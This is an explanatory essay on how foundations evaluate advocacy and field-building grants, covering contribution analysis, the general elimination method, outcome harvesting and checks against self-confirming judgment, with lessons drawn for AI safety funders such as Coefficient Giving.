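# How foundations evaluate advocacy and field-building, and what AI safety funders can learn from it

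## Why field-building is hard to evaluate, and what a fair test requires

Field-building adds people, organisations, money or shared knowledge to a field, as opposed to doing the field's research or policy work directly. Examples include funding scholarships, a conference series or a training course in a young discipline. Outreach is the part of field-building that brings ideas to people outside the field, for example through videos, courses and events. As with policy advocacy, the results of field-building usually take years to appear, and many other things can cause or prevent them. Foundations therefore developed ways to judge such grants without seeing the end result. Funders of AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, now face the same task with rapidly growing budgets.

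Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024, is a typical field-building organisation. It runs a research training programme called SPAR, supports university groups and holds in-person workshops of about 30 people each. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million for two years of this work from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the largest funder in AI safety. BlueDot Impact does outreach through online courses that introduce AI safety to students and professionals. More than 4,500 people had enrolled by October 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

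The money behind such organisations has grown quickly. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building together, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It gives no separate figure for field-building. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a grant-making platform compiles from public information and best guesses, covers the other funders as well:

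| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32M | about $138M |

The rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The true totals are somewhat lower because some money is counted twice, such as when Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot and BlueDot passes part of it on. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because Manifund added up two public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general.

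### The feedback problem

AI safety funders ultimately want to lower the chance of catastrophe from AI, but nobody can observe whether that chance has fallen in time to guide next year's grants. If no catastrophe happens, the funded work may have helped, or the danger may have been small all along. A catastrophe would come too late to inform funding decisions, and it wouldn't prove that the work had failed, since the work may still have lowered the odds. A food bank's results are much easier to measure because its staff can count the people they feed each day.

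So funders look at more readily available signs, which they choose themselves. When Coefficient Giving listed its successes in 2025, it cited BlueDot's enrolments and a report from MATS, a research training programme, that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. A year later, Coefficient Giving offered its own rising spending totals as a proxy for the number of good opportunities it was finding, while stressing that moving money is not the goal. These signs carry some information, but each can also change for reasons unrelated to success. Enrolment can rise because a course is good or because AI is in the news, and spending can rise because opportunities improve or because grantmakers lower their standards.

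### Attribution, contribution and counterfactual

Claims about a grant's effect vary in strength. Suppose a physics graduate takes an online course on AI safety and joins a safety research group a year later. Attribution is the claim that the course caused a given share of this result, such as half or all of it. Contribution is the weaker claim that the course was one of the causes, perhaps alongside a friend in the group and a worrying news story. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the course. If the graduate would have joined the group anyway, in the same month and with the same skills, the course made no difference to the outcome.

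Unlike shares of credit, counterfactual effects need not add up to the total. If the graduate needed both the course and a travel grant from a second funder to join the group, both funders can truthfully report that the field would have one fewer researcher without them. Adding their reports together counts her twice. If two courses were each enough to persuade her, removing either one would have changed nothing, so neither organiser can claim a counterfactual effect, even though she needed at least one of the courses.

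Kairos's own figures show how these claims get mixed together in practice. Kairos identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff then confirmed each case by hand. Kairos concedes that the counterfactual is harder to establish, but judges a large fraction of the outcomes "predominantly attributable" to its efforts, partly because many of these people had dealt only with Kairos and partly because of surveys before and after its programmes. This is some evidence of contribution but weaker evidence of attribution, since news coverage may have influenced someone who has dealt with only one AI safety organisation. Kairos reports that applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and that many applicants say recent AI models and incidents prompted their interest.

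### The case for trained judgment

One influential response to these difficulties is to give up on formal measurement and rely on people who know the field well. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, who had directed policy and research at a large foundation, argued for evaluating political advocacy in the United States this way.

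Teles and Schmitt argue that politics is nonlinear. An effort can look dead for years and then succeed within months, or look healthy and collapse. They compare the campaign for health care reform with the campaign for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions. Both ran for many years, were well funded, and won support from business. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt allow that the difference may have been mainly luck. If so, an evaluator who graded the two campaigns by their results would have learned little about which was better run. Interim results are not much more reliable. A victory in one state may be a fluke, a small reform may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, and an early success may prompt opponents to organize.

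Opponents also adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls once signalled mass support, but it became nearly useless when everyone did it. Public interest lawsuits were a new tactic in the 1970s and became less effective as their targets built organisations to fight back. Best practices drawn from past victories therefore go out of date, partly because the losing side learns from its defeats. This premise fits field-building less well than the others, because an introductory course or a research fellowship seldom has an organised opponent studying how to defeat it.

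Credit is also hard to assign. Many groups claim decisive credit for any law that passes, yet health care reform drew on academic research, roundtables with small business and political organising unrelated to health. One organisation's work can also benefit others. Teles and Schmitt mention the writing fellowships at *The American Prospect*, a magazine that trained young journalists and regularly lost them to more prominent employers. That looks like a staffing problem if the magazine is evaluated alone, but supplying the wider field with journalists was the point of the programme.

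Teles and Schmitt conclude from these premises that funders should stop grading single projects. Funders should instead diversify their grants and judge the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period, as an investor looks at total returns. Better still, they should evaluate the advocates by asking whether an organisation attracts able people, reads its surroundings well and changes course when a tactic stops working. Teles and Schmitt say this takes trained judgment, and their model is the intelligence analyst, who pieces together a picture from sources she knows to be incomplete or dishonest.

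The argument against grading single projects by their outcomes is strong, and most of it applies to AI safety. Judging the organisation instead is a more doubtful remedy, mainly because an evaluator has to ask the organisation's peers about its standing. Teles and Schmitt warn that leaders with close personal links are likely to rate each other too generously, while competitors for the same money may be too harsh. Outsiders may not hear the truth at all. This problem is hard to avoid in a field as small as AI safety. Manifund's estimates of staff at all the funders it lists add up to about 140 full-time people. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, tells applicants that a new grantmaker would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year.

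Another weakness of portfolio judgment is that no result can count against the portfolio unless the funder says in advance how long it will wait and what it expects to see by then. Teles and Schmitt rightly note that an investment in an issue where nothing has happened for a long time may still have been a sound use of money, so a lack of progress alone doesn't show that the portfolio failed.

### The reply, and a look back

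The reply came from the Walton Family Foundation, which had been evaluating advocates by the methods under attack. *Advocacy Isn't Soft*, by Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, describes how the foundation judged three grants to the New Teacher Project (TNTP), a nonprofit that promotes effective teaching. With the first grant, TNTP produced a report in which it argued that school districts treat teachers as interchangeable. The US education secretary, Arne Duncan, cited the report in a speech soon after its release in June 2009, and the foundation took the citation as clear and objective evidence of impact.

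For later grants, the foundation and TNTP wrote down their expectations first. They used a logic model, which is close to what other funders call a theory of change. It lays out the steps from a funder's activities to the result it wants, with the assumption behind each step. In the 2011 grant, the steps ran from a second research report to media coverage, then to downloads of the report from TNTP's website. For each measure, the foundation requires a statement of who will achieve what, by when, to what extent, and how anyone will know. Grantees can use a formal amendment process to change their goals midway. They also write a narrative account, which helps the foundation interpret the findings but does not directly influence them.

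This answers Teles and Schmitt on one point, by showing that an advocacy grant can have a standard that is written down beforehand and that the grantee might miss. The worked example is less convincing about impact. Coverage and downloads measure attention, and even with the secretary's speech they don't establish whether teacher policy would have been the same without the report. The foundation also had no formal framework yet for the first grant, so it recognised the speech as proof of success only after it happened.

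Teles and Schmitt later returned to the subject in *A shield not a sword*, an interview with the consultancy Firetail. Teles recalled that he had meant the essay as "more of a shield than a sword", for advocates to use against donors who wanted proof of success before a project had begun. He named report downloads as a typical vanity metric. He would want to see what an organisation measures to improve its own work, but worried that such measures turn into an audit once a donor looks at them. Firetail concluded from the conversation that it is better to assess an organisation's contribution in context than to attribute results to it in isolation. Schmitt complained that "so much evaluation is just self-justification" and advised funders to study what they do not already know.

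That advice is hard to dispute, but funders can use it to dismiss reasonable demands for proof as well as foolish ones. An expert who trusts her own judgment can rationalize her choices as easily as a foundation that relies on a spreadsheet. Neither side of the dispute explains how a funder would find out that its favoured work had failed.

### How a favourable verdict comes about without bad faith

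A self-confirming judgment is an evaluation whose design would have produced a favourable verdict whether or not the work succeeded. In a hypothetical example, a funder is 50% confident that a programme worked. If 95% of successful programmes and 90% of failed ones would get a favourable verdict, that verdict should raise the funder's confidence only to about 51%. If only 30% of failed programmes would get a favourable verdict, the same verdict should raise it to 76%. The two reports might read identically, but the second is stronger evidence because a failed programme would have been less likely to get a favourable verdict.

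This can happen without anyone cheating. *How Shortcuts Cut Us Short* (Beer and Coffman, 2014) describes five "cognitive traps" in foundations' decisions. Confirmation bias leads people to seek out evidence for what they already believe and overlook the rest. Escalation of commitment makes them stick with a failing investment because they have already put so much into it. Availability bias makes a vivid story seem more typical than it is, and bounded awareness makes people miss relevant facts outside the area they are watching. Groupthink occurs when a group's wish for harmony overrides a realistic look at the alternatives.

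In a foundation, these can follow one another. A programme officer plans a strategy after interviewing experts, most of whom she already knows, and sets aside a dissenting one as an outlier. She spends a year polishing the plan before her board sees it. When the first results are mixed, she reads the ambiguous ones as encouraging and checks the bad ones for errors. She remembers the most striking success from her site visits and puts it in her presentation. Her colleagues have worked together for years and do not want to spoil the meeting. Then the same people who approved the grant decide whether to renew it, which Beer and Coffman list as one of the conditions that make escalation more likely. She may be sincere at every step. Beer and Coffman also say that expertise makes people overconfident and therefore more prone to confirmation bias.

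Beer and Coffman draw on general psychology research and illustrate it with examples from philanthropy, but they did not measure how often foundations go wrong. More direct evidence comes from the neighbouring field of international development, where the World Bank ran experiments on 4,724 of its own staff and 1,148 staff of the UK's Department for International Development. The most striking result was that staff showed confirmation bias in line with their ideological leanings, even though their organisations had an explicit mission to decide impartially on the evidence. Foundation staff have less reason than most to notice such errors, because the consequences of ignoring bad news are often unclear in philanthropy, according to an article on disconfirming evidence in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

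To speed up its work, Coefficient Giving now typically requires active sign-off from only one person besides the grant's main investigator. It believes that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, which would make delay harmful. But fewer people can now object before the money goes out, so an honest evaluation afterwards is more valuable. Coefficient Giving has shown that it can admit a mistake. In 2025 it wrote that it had been slow to act on the view that AI progress was raising the returns to technical safety work, and that other funders could correct its blind spots.

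Beer and Coffman's remedies include appointing a devil's advocate, inviting outsiders, asking for bad news, and bringing in decision-makers who took no part in the original decision. They caution that grantees competing for a foundation's money are unlikely to volunteer bad news.

### Five checks

The following questions turn the worry about self-confirming judgment into something that a reader can put to any evaluation.

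1. Did someone fix the standard of success in advance? If not, the evaluator can choose whichever sign happened to turn out well.
2. Does the evidence come from disinterested people? Those who gain from a good verdict tend to remember, select and interpret in its favour.
3. Did the evaluator count the denominator, meaning everyone or everything the programme could have affected, including the failures and those it never reached? Ten success stories mean one thing among 20 participants and another among 2,000.
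4. Did the evaluator test rival explanations, that is, other causes that could account for the same result? Without such a test, a programme can collect credit for a trend that would have carried its participants along anyway.
5. Could a bad verdict have changed the funding? If the money was safe in any case, nobody had much reason to look hard for failure.

The second check requires more than hiring an outside consultant. *Things you Wanted to Know about Bias in Evaluations but Never Dared to Think* (2014), an article on evaluation in international development, argues that professional evaluators' incentives make false positives all too likely in statistical work, and that cognitive biases do similar damage in qualitative studies. On the fifth check, Coffman and her co-authors describe a 2007 meeting at which a programme director praised an interim evaluation as well written, then added,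 "I don't know what to do with it." An evaluation can pass the first four checks and still leave a director unsure how to use it.

A programme may be excellent even if its evaluation fails several checks, but readers then have less reason to believe the verdict. The Walton foundation's later grants to TNTP, for example, clearly pass the first check, and press coverage is at least partly independent of the grantee. But *Advocacy Isn't Soft* describes no test of the rival explanation that the education department was already moving in TNTP's direction.

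### The workshops and the lab

An invented example makes it easier to compare methods on the same facts. A foundation pays an organiser to hold six weekend workshops on AI safety within a year, with 30 participants at each and 180 in all. Two years later, a university opens an AI safety lab with a professor and five researchers. The professor and two of the researchers had attended one of the workshops. The organiser now applies for a second grant and presents the lab as a result of the first.

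The claim is plausible, but other events could also explain the lab. After the workshop, the university won a government grant for AI research, a widely reported AI incident led students to ask for courses on the subject, and another funder paid for the professor's sabbatical. Nobody knows whether she had planned a lab before she signed up for the workshop, and nobody has followed the other 177 participants or the people the organiser turned away.

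The foundation could examine the claim using contribution analysis, outcome harvesting, theory-of-change milestones or an expert panel. It could also ask the lab's staff what shaped their careers, as Coefficient Giving has done in surveys across the field. The foundation has three months to decide on the second grant, and the lab has not yet published a paper.

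## Contribution analysis in advocacy campaigns

Contribution analysis is a procedure for judging whether an activity was one of the causes of a result. John Mayne introduced it in 1999, drawing on his work at Canada's Office of the Auditor General. Government agencies could often measure whether employment or public health had improved, but they struggled to show what their programmes had contributed. According to Nielsen and Lemire's *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (2026), Mayne at first only wanted to make more use of monitoring data that agencies already held. By 2011 he was presenting the procedure as an alternative to randomised trials for complex programmes. Advocacy evaluators need such an alternative because a campaign often targets a single legislature or court, so they have no comparison group.

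### Mayne's six steps

Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, divides the work as follows:

1. Set out the attribution problem. The evaluator chooses a specific causal question and asks what evidence would persuade the funder that the programme made a difference.
2. Develop a theory of change and identify the risks to it, including other factors that could have influenced the outcome.
3. Gather the existing evidence on the theory.
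4. Assemble a contribution story, meaning an account of how the programme helped to bring about the result, and look for its weak points.
5. Seek out additional evidence on those weak points.
6. Revise and strengthen the story.

According to TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing*, the only new data the evaluator collects before step 5 come from talking to the programme's own people and perhaps from consulting experts or searching the literature. The first draft of the contribution story therefore depends heavily on people who would like the programme to look good, and the evaluator consults most outsiders only after writing it.

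Mayne also set conditions for believing the finished story. Brousselle (2026), in *Contribution analysis*, lists five things he wanted evaluators to check:

- The theory of change is plausible.
- The programme carried out its activities as the theory describes.
- Evidence confirms the key elements of the theory.
- The evaluator has identified and examined other influencing factors.
- The evaluator has disproved the key alternative explanations, or can say how far the evidence goes against them.

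A programme can satisfy the first three conditions without making any difference, as with a well-run course whose graduates would have taken the same jobs anyway. The last two conditions therefore provide most of the protection against a false claim. They differ because an influencing factor contributes to the result alongside the programme, while an alternative explanation would account for the result without it.

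Late in his career, Mayne adopted a definition from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which a cause is often an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Suppose a short circuit burns down a house. The short circuit wasn't sufficient, because the fire also required dry timber nearby and a broken sprinkler. But it was a necessary part of that combination, because the timber and broken sprinkler wouldn't have caused a fire without it. The combination was sufficient but not necessary, because houses also burn down for other reasons.

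This definition suits advocacy because campaigns rarely succeed without help from events. But under it, a campaign can contribute to an outcome and still have no counterfactual effect, just as the house would have burned anyway if an arsonist had already been on his way. A funder who takes "the campaign contributed" to mean "the campaign was worth paying for" overlooks this possibility.

### A foreign-aid coalition and a presidential directive

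*Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, a brief by Kane, Levine and colleagues for the Center for Evaluation Innovation, is the standard guide for advocacy evaluators. One of its examples is the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network (MFAN), a coalition that campaigns for reform of US foreign aid. The Hewlett Foundation commissioned a three-person team to study MFAN's results from its launch in 2008 to 2016. The team applied contribution analysis to four federal policies, including PPD-6, the first presidential directive on global development, which President Obama signed in 2010.

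For step 1, the evaluators replaced the broad question of whether MFAN had influence with narrower ones. Kane and Levine (2018) explained in a talk on the brief that the evaluators asked to what extent and how MFAN contributed to the directive being issued, to its content, and to the key changes that resulted from it. The answers could differ, since a coalition might supply some of a directive's text even if the president had decided to issue it before any coalition approached him.

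Step 2 requires a theory of change for each question. For the directive's content, a simple theory would be that MFAN's members agreed on a set of reforms and proposed them to the officials drafting the directive, the officials accepted them, and the reforms appeared in the signed text. An obvious rival explanation is that the officials already favored these reforms and would have written much the same text without MFAN.

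In step 3, Kane and Levine advise evaluators to clarify what evidence would support or disconfirm each link, then gather it, starting with those closest to the advocacy. In the chain above, dated drafts would be especially informative. If a passage was already in an official draft before MFAN proposed it, MFAN's proposal can't explain that passage. The link looks much stronger if the passage first appeared a week after a meeting with MFAN, in MFAN's wording.

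In step 4, the evaluators write a narrative of the "emerging consensus view" about the contribution, including the main alternative explanations and the gaps in the evidence. In step 5, they consider whether interviewing policymakers might harm the advocacy before seeking interviews. This caution is reasonable, but it can exclude the policymakers best placed to contradict the coalition. In step 6, the evaluators revise the narrative and present evidence for and against it.

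The evaluators relied on extensive surveys and interviews. *MFAN Evaluation Finds Focused, Effective Coalition Shaping Foreign Assistance Policy* (Ingran, San Martin and Veillette, 2017), written for the coalition, reports their major finding that MFAN had helped bring reform principles into the mainstream of the foreign aid debate. The evaluators concluded that the network helped its members achieve more together than they would have alone, that its focus on effectiveness united a divided aid community, and that its work with Congress fostered bipartisan support for reform. They also found that it had missed opportunities, particularly over congressional directives and presidential initiatives that made aid less flexible.

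These conclusions are broader than the questions about PPD-6. It is easier to show that MFAN helped spread a set of principles over eight years than that it changed the text of one directive. The claim that members achieved more together is also counterfactual, and surveys and interviews are weak evidence for it because nobody observed the members working apart. Ingran and colleagues name no rival explanation in their summary, though MFAN published the full evaluation on its website. According to RK Evaluation & Strategies' *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation*, a project page by one of the firms involved, the evaluators worked "in close collaboration with MFAN". That would have given them good access to documents and people but made them somewhat less independent of the coalition.

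Showing that a campaign contributed to a policy also doesn't show how much the policy was worth. Another of the four policies was an initiative at USAID, the US government's aid agency, to send more money directly to local organisations. By July 2025, USAID had been shut down (MFAN, 2025). MFAN may well have contributed to the initiative, but to judge what that was worth, a funder would also need to know how long the policy lasted and what it did for people.

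### The general elimination method

The philosopher and evaluator Michael Scriven proposed the general elimination method for testing rival explanations. The evaluator lists every cause that could have produced the result and the trace each would have left, then looks for those traces and rules out the causes whose traces are missing. This is stricter than mentioning a few rival explanations and calling them less convincing. Scriven took the idea for the method from detective work, in which a criminal's habitual methods can link him to a crime.

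The procedure can go wrong in two ways. If the true cause is missing from the list, eliminating the others makes the wrong answer look stronger. The evaluator may also rule out a cause too readily because she found no trace of it. A missing trace counts against a cause only if she would probably have found one had the cause been at work. If both parties wanted to keep a conversation private, for instance, the absence of a public statement is weak evidence that it never happened.

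In *Advocacy Impact Evaluation*, Patton (2008) describes how he used the method to evaluate a campaign to influence a US Supreme Court decision. Several foundations had committed over $2 million to a final nine-month push. One of them, The Atlantic Philanthropies, commissioned the evaluation because its staff and board wanted to know whether money for judicial advocacy made any discernible difference. Patton examined to what extent, if at all, the final push had influenced the Court.

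Patton's team interviewed 45 people who were directly involved in the campaign or knew about it or the case, including the attorneys who had argued each side before the Court. The team also read hundreds of documents, including the briefs and opinions, more than 30 other court documents, the campaign's confidential files and over 20 scholarly works on the Supreme Court. No informant knew the full story, so the team compared their accounts with one another and with the documents. Patton concluded that the final push "contributed significantly to the Court's decision".

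This is far more evidence than most advocacy evaluations collect, and the attorney on the losing side had little reason to flatter the campaign. The main difficulty is that the justices deliberate in private. Their opinions give the official legal reasons but not the discussions in chambers, and Patton admits that until justices or clerks talk about the case, "we are left to speculate". Scholarly literature supports the general claim that justices respond to the society around them, but it doesn't establish that these justices responded to this campaign.

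Patton says the team eliminated rival explanations until the most compelling one remained, but the details of the case are confidential. The campaign had avoided publicity so as not to provoke opposition, and its leaders feared that a public report would endanger later work. Everyone at a review meeting agreed to circulate only paper copies, and only among those who had run or funded the campaign. Readers therefore cannot check how Patton ruled out each rival explanation. One serious rival is the groundwork that activists had laid over the previous five years, along with organising and legal challenges that in some cases went back decades. If that work had already made the decision likely, the last $2 million may have changed little. Other possible explanations are the justices' own reading of precedent and the skill of the attorneys, whom the Court would have heard with or without publicity.

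The participants also reviewed and corrected the written case study. This is a good way to catch factual errors, and Patton considers it part of ethical research. But he writes of the key players that "it was their story and we simply had the privilege of recording it". An evaluator who sees his role this way may find it harder to tell those players that the Court would have ruled the same way without them.

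### What happens on a normal budget

Few evaluators have Patton's access or time. *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* (Hopkins, 2021) draws on five advocacy evaluations by Itad, a British consultancy. Each took six to 18 months and covered a group of advocacy organisations. Hopkins's teams never completed the six steps fully or in order. When she asked an audience at a 2019 UK Evaluation Society conference whether anyone had, nobody raised a hand. She often prefers to say that her approach "draws on contribution analysis".

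Some obstacles were practical. Clients asked about the influence of their work in general, which is too broad a question to test. Busy advocates had little time to help build a theory of change. In one study of a policy change in Germany, the evaluators wanted a member of parliament to verify their findings, but coalition negotiations after an election disrupted parliament throughout the data collection, so the evaluators had to soften some findings and add caveats.

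Shortages do the most damage at step 5. Every extra link in the theory of change needs its own evidence, and Hopkins reports that evaluators seldom have the resources to examine more than a few rival explanations closely. Evaluators and clients may also be tired by this step and drawn towards the claims in their first draft. Hopkins singles out confirmation bias as the danger here. One of her remedies is to appoint a different team member as "bias detector" in each session to challenge colleagues' claims.

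So budgets tend to run short at the step where the team is supposed to check its story with outsiders and against rival explanations. A bias detector costs little and probably helps, but she can't make up for interviews the team couldn't afford. Two of Hopkins's other suggestions save money but may add to the problem. She recommends sharing early findings with clients so that the team can pursue only the leads that interest them, and she suggests that evidence thresholds may vary with how much a part of the theory interests the client. Unless the client is unusually curious about failure, both suggestions direct effort away from unwelcome explanations.

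Others have had experiences like Hopkins's. Nielsen and Lemire quote two practitioners, Delahais and Toulemonde, who wrote after five years of using the procedure that they could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal issues. Nielsen and Lemire reviewed 53 publications, 20 of them by Mayne. They repeat another scholar's suggestion that some evaluations are contribution analysis "only in name but not in practice", and they propose draft quality standards under which evaluators would identify the most important alternative explanations, justify which causal links they test, describe how they followed the steps, and test their hypotheses systematically and transparently.

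The standards would make weak work easier to spot, since readers could at least see which rival explanations an evaluator had considered. But no item in the draft requires evaluators to state in advance which findings would make them abandon the contribution claim. Nielsen and Lemire searched mainly for articles in evaluation journals. They summarise many applications whose authors found the method useful, but evaluators and their clients can find a method useful even if it has never produced an unfavourable verdict.

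Sightsavers, an international charity that works on eye health and disability, provides an example of that difference. From 2017 to 2022 it ran a €12.7 million programme in four West and Central African countries, partly to influence government policy. An external evaluation in 2021 measured progress against the programme's original objectives. Sightsavers found this of little use for advocacy, because one of its main successes, a national eye health policy in Sierra Leone, had not been among those objectives. Its policy team piloted contribution analysis as an alternative in 2023, and Sightsavers' *Reflections on contribution analysis* (2026) describes that pilot.

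The team selected the Sierra Leone policy and a revision of Senegal's electoral code, both of which it already regarded as key achievements. It interviewed 11 people in Senegal and nine in Sierra Leone, including officials, partner organisations and its own staff. Through the interviews, the team learned more about how the policies came about and the part other organisations had played. But the interviews took so much time that Sightsavers considers it unrealistic to cover every advocacy achievement this way. It recommends using contribution analysis to complement its existing evaluations, much like a set of case studies.

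That recommendation seems right, because the pilot could hardly have shown that the advocacy had failed. The team chose two successes and asked people who had taken part how those successes came about. Partners responded very positively, and Sightsavers contrasts this with other evaluation approaches that people can take as criticism. The goodwill probably made the interviews richer, but it may also mean that nobody expected to hear anything unpleasant.

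### Can an evaluator always write a good story?

Sceptics can object that a competent evaluator can always write a plausible contribution story. Any active organisation holds meetings, publishes reports and has friendly contacts, and some of this activity will have preceded whatever outcome is being evaluated. Parts of the procedure add to this suspicion. Step 6 is to "revise and strengthen" the story, and Kane and Levine advise cutting extraneous details to make it more logically persuasive. Mayne wrote that the analysis either confirms the theory of change or suggests revisions to it. If a programme had no effect, an evaluator could revise the story several times, reducing the programme's role each time, and still credit it with some contribution.

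Defenders can reply that rival explanations and traces limit what an honest evaluator can write. If an evaluator claims that the officials took a passage from MFAN, finding that passage in an earlier draft undermines her claim. Evaluations that test one claim at a time can also disappoint a programme's supporters. For example, the UK government's *Synthesis of evidence and conclusions* on LFFN, a programme that supported full-fibre broadband, found that the programme had not changed suppliers' underlying strategies. It had brought some building work forward and modestly extended existing plans, but the main drivers of expansion were private investment and other public programmes.

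Contribution analysis can give an unwelcome answer, but only when the evaluator has specified evidence that would be unlikely to appear without the programme. Some evaluators use probabilities to state how unlikely that evidence would be, a variant that Nielsen and Lemire call "contribution tracing".

Suppose that, in the invented example of the workshops and the lab, an evaluator is 50% confident that the workshop contributed to the lab. She asks the professor, who says the workshop was valuable. Suppose also that the professor would be 95% likely to say this if the workshop had contributed and 80% likely if it hadn't, since polite people praise events they have attended. The evaluator's confidence should then rise only to about 54%.

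Now suppose the evaluator looks for an email, sent soon after the workshop, in which the professor asks the organiser to put her in touch with two participants about starting a lab. The evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance of finding one if the workshop contributed and a 10% chance if it didn't. Finding the email should raise the evaluator's confidence that the workshop contributed from 50% to about 86%, and failing to find it should lower that confidence to about 31%. These results are not precise because the probabilities are guesses, but writing the probabilities down lets a colleague challenge them before anyone has searched the inbox.

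### Applying the steps to the lab

The organiser's claim that the lab is "a result" of the workshops is too vague for step 1. Better questions would be whether the workshop contributed to the professor's decision to propose a lab and whether it affected whom she hired. For step 2, the theory of change might be that the professor met capable researchers at the workshop and came to see a lab as feasible. She then wrote a proposal, won the university's approval and recruited two of the people she had met. Each link could fail separately. For example, she might have known both researchers for years, or attended the workshop because she was already planning the lab.

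The elimination method then gives the foundation a list of things to look for:

| Possible cause | Trace it would probably leave | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The workshop | A first proposal written after the workshop, using ideas or contacts from it | She had already proposed the lab and knew both researchers |
| Her earlier plans | Notes, emails or funding applications from before she signed up | Earlier documents commit her to a different project |
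| The government grant | A budget in which the grant pays for the lab's posts | The university had approved and funded the lab before it won the grant |
| Student demand after the AI incident | Department minutes that mention requests for courses | The university approved the lab before the incident |
| The sabbatical | A proposal that she drafted during her leave | She had finished the proposal before the leave began |

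Several of these causes may have worked together. The grant may have paid for a lab that the professor thought of at the workshop and planned during her sabbatical. Evidence for the grant therefore doesn't count against the workshop, and the evaluator shouldn't look for a single cause in the table. But if she had already decided before the workshop to open the lab with the same people, the workshop would explain little. The foundation has only three months, so it should first check whether she had made these plans, which a few dated documents might settle.

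For steps 3 and 4, the evaluator could draft a story from application forms, the organiser's records and a conversation with the professor. In step 5 she should talk to people who gain nothing from crediting the workshop, such as the administrator who handled the lab's approval. The sabbatical's funder is less disinterested, since it may want credit for the lab. If the records are missing or ambiguous, the evaluator should leave the claim unresolved in step 6 rather than rely on the professor's good opinion of the workshop.

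Strong evidence that a foundation contributed to a policy change does not establish how much it contributed. *Assessing a Foundation's Contribution to Public-Policy Change* (Masters, Barsoum and colleagues, 2016) offers a way to describe the size of a contribution without inventing a percentage. Based on a review of ten years of grants by The California Wellness Foundation and more than 25 related policy outcomes, it uses three dimensions: the role of the foundation's grantees relative to other organisations, the prominence of the foundation's own role and funding relative to other funders, and how closely the policy change matched the foundation's goals.

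In the lab example, the first dimension compares the organiser with the university and anyone else who helped to set up the lab. The second compares the foundation with the government and the funder of the sabbatical, both of which may have paid far more towards the lab. The third is whether the lab will work on the safety problems the foundation cares about, which is hard to judge before the lab has published a paper. A foundation could score high on one dimension and low on another, so the three are more informative than just saying it "contributed". However, they describe a contribution that has already been established, so the foundation still has to test rival explanations.

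### The five checks

The three advocacy evaluations do unevenly on the checks for self-confirming judgment:

| Check | MFAN | Supreme Court campaign | Sightsavers pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed in advance | No, the evaluators chose the policies in retrospect | Partly: the target was clear, but "significantly" had no stated threshold | No, the team picked known successes |
| Disinterested evidence | Partly: outside evaluators worked closely with MFAN | Partly: both sides' attorneys spoke, and participants reviewed the text | Partly: officials spoke, but the charity's staff ran the study |
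| Denominator counted | Partly: the study included missed opportunities | No, it covered a single campaign | No, it covered two successes and no failures |
| Rival explanations tested | The method requires it, but MFAN's summary names none | Yes, by Patton's account, but outsiders cannot check | Weakly: the team recorded other actors' roles |
| Bad verdict able to change funding | Unclear | Yes, for future judicial advocacy | No, the programme had already ended |

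A foundation can easily fix some of these weaknesses. When it makes the grant, it can choose the outcome and write down the expected traces. It can also tell the grantee which finding would end the funding, and pay for step 5 separately so that there is still money for outside interviews after the first draft.

The denominator is harder, because contribution analysis usually starts from a result that somebody has noticed. In the lab example, an evaluator could carry out all six steps perfectly without contacting the other 177 participants. She might correctly find that the workshop helped create the lab, but miss that several of those participants left with a poor impression of AI safety and lost interest in the field. To learn whether six more workshops are worth the money, the foundation will also have to follow up with the other participants.

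## Outcome harvesting in Oxfam Novib's global programme

Outcome harvesting starts with a search for results, while contribution analysis usually starts from one known result. A single outcome harvesting evaluation can collect hundreds of results. Ricardo Wilson-Grau, an evaluation consultant, developed the method with colleagues from about 2004. In *Outcome Harvesting*, a short guide for the Ford Foundation, Wilson-Grau and Britt (2012) recommend it for advocacy and other work whose results are hard to predict.

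In an outcome harvest, evaluators start from a change that has already happened and work back to find out whether and how the programme contributed. Other evaluations often start from the programme's plan and check whether the planned results appeared. Harvesting avoids the problem Sightsavers had in Sierra Leone, where its success was not among the original objectives.

### From a change back to its causes

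Wilson-Grau and Britt define an outcome as a change in the behaviour, relationships, actions, activities, policies or practices of a person, group or institution. Greater awareness alone doesn't count. A workshop that makes participants more worried about AI produces an outcome only if one of them then does something differently, such as quitting her job to do safety research.

The method has six steps:

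1. Design the harvest. The evaluator and the people who will use the findings agree on the questions to answer and on how much detail to record about each outcome.
2. Gather data and draft descriptions. The evaluator searches reports, press releases and other records for changes, and for anything the programme did to influence them.
3. Work with the organisation. Its staff correct the drafts and add outcomes that the documents missed.
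4. Substantiate. The evaluator asks independent people who know about the outcomes whether the descriptions are accurate.
5. Analyse and interpret. The evaluator sorts the outcomes, for example by objective, country and year, and looks for patterns that answer the questions from step 1.
6. Support the use of the findings. The evaluator suggests points for discussion and may lead the discussion.

Goele Scheers, who helped develop the method, now teaches it as five steps by combining the original second and third, according to an account of her webinar on Capacity4dev, a European Union website for development workers.

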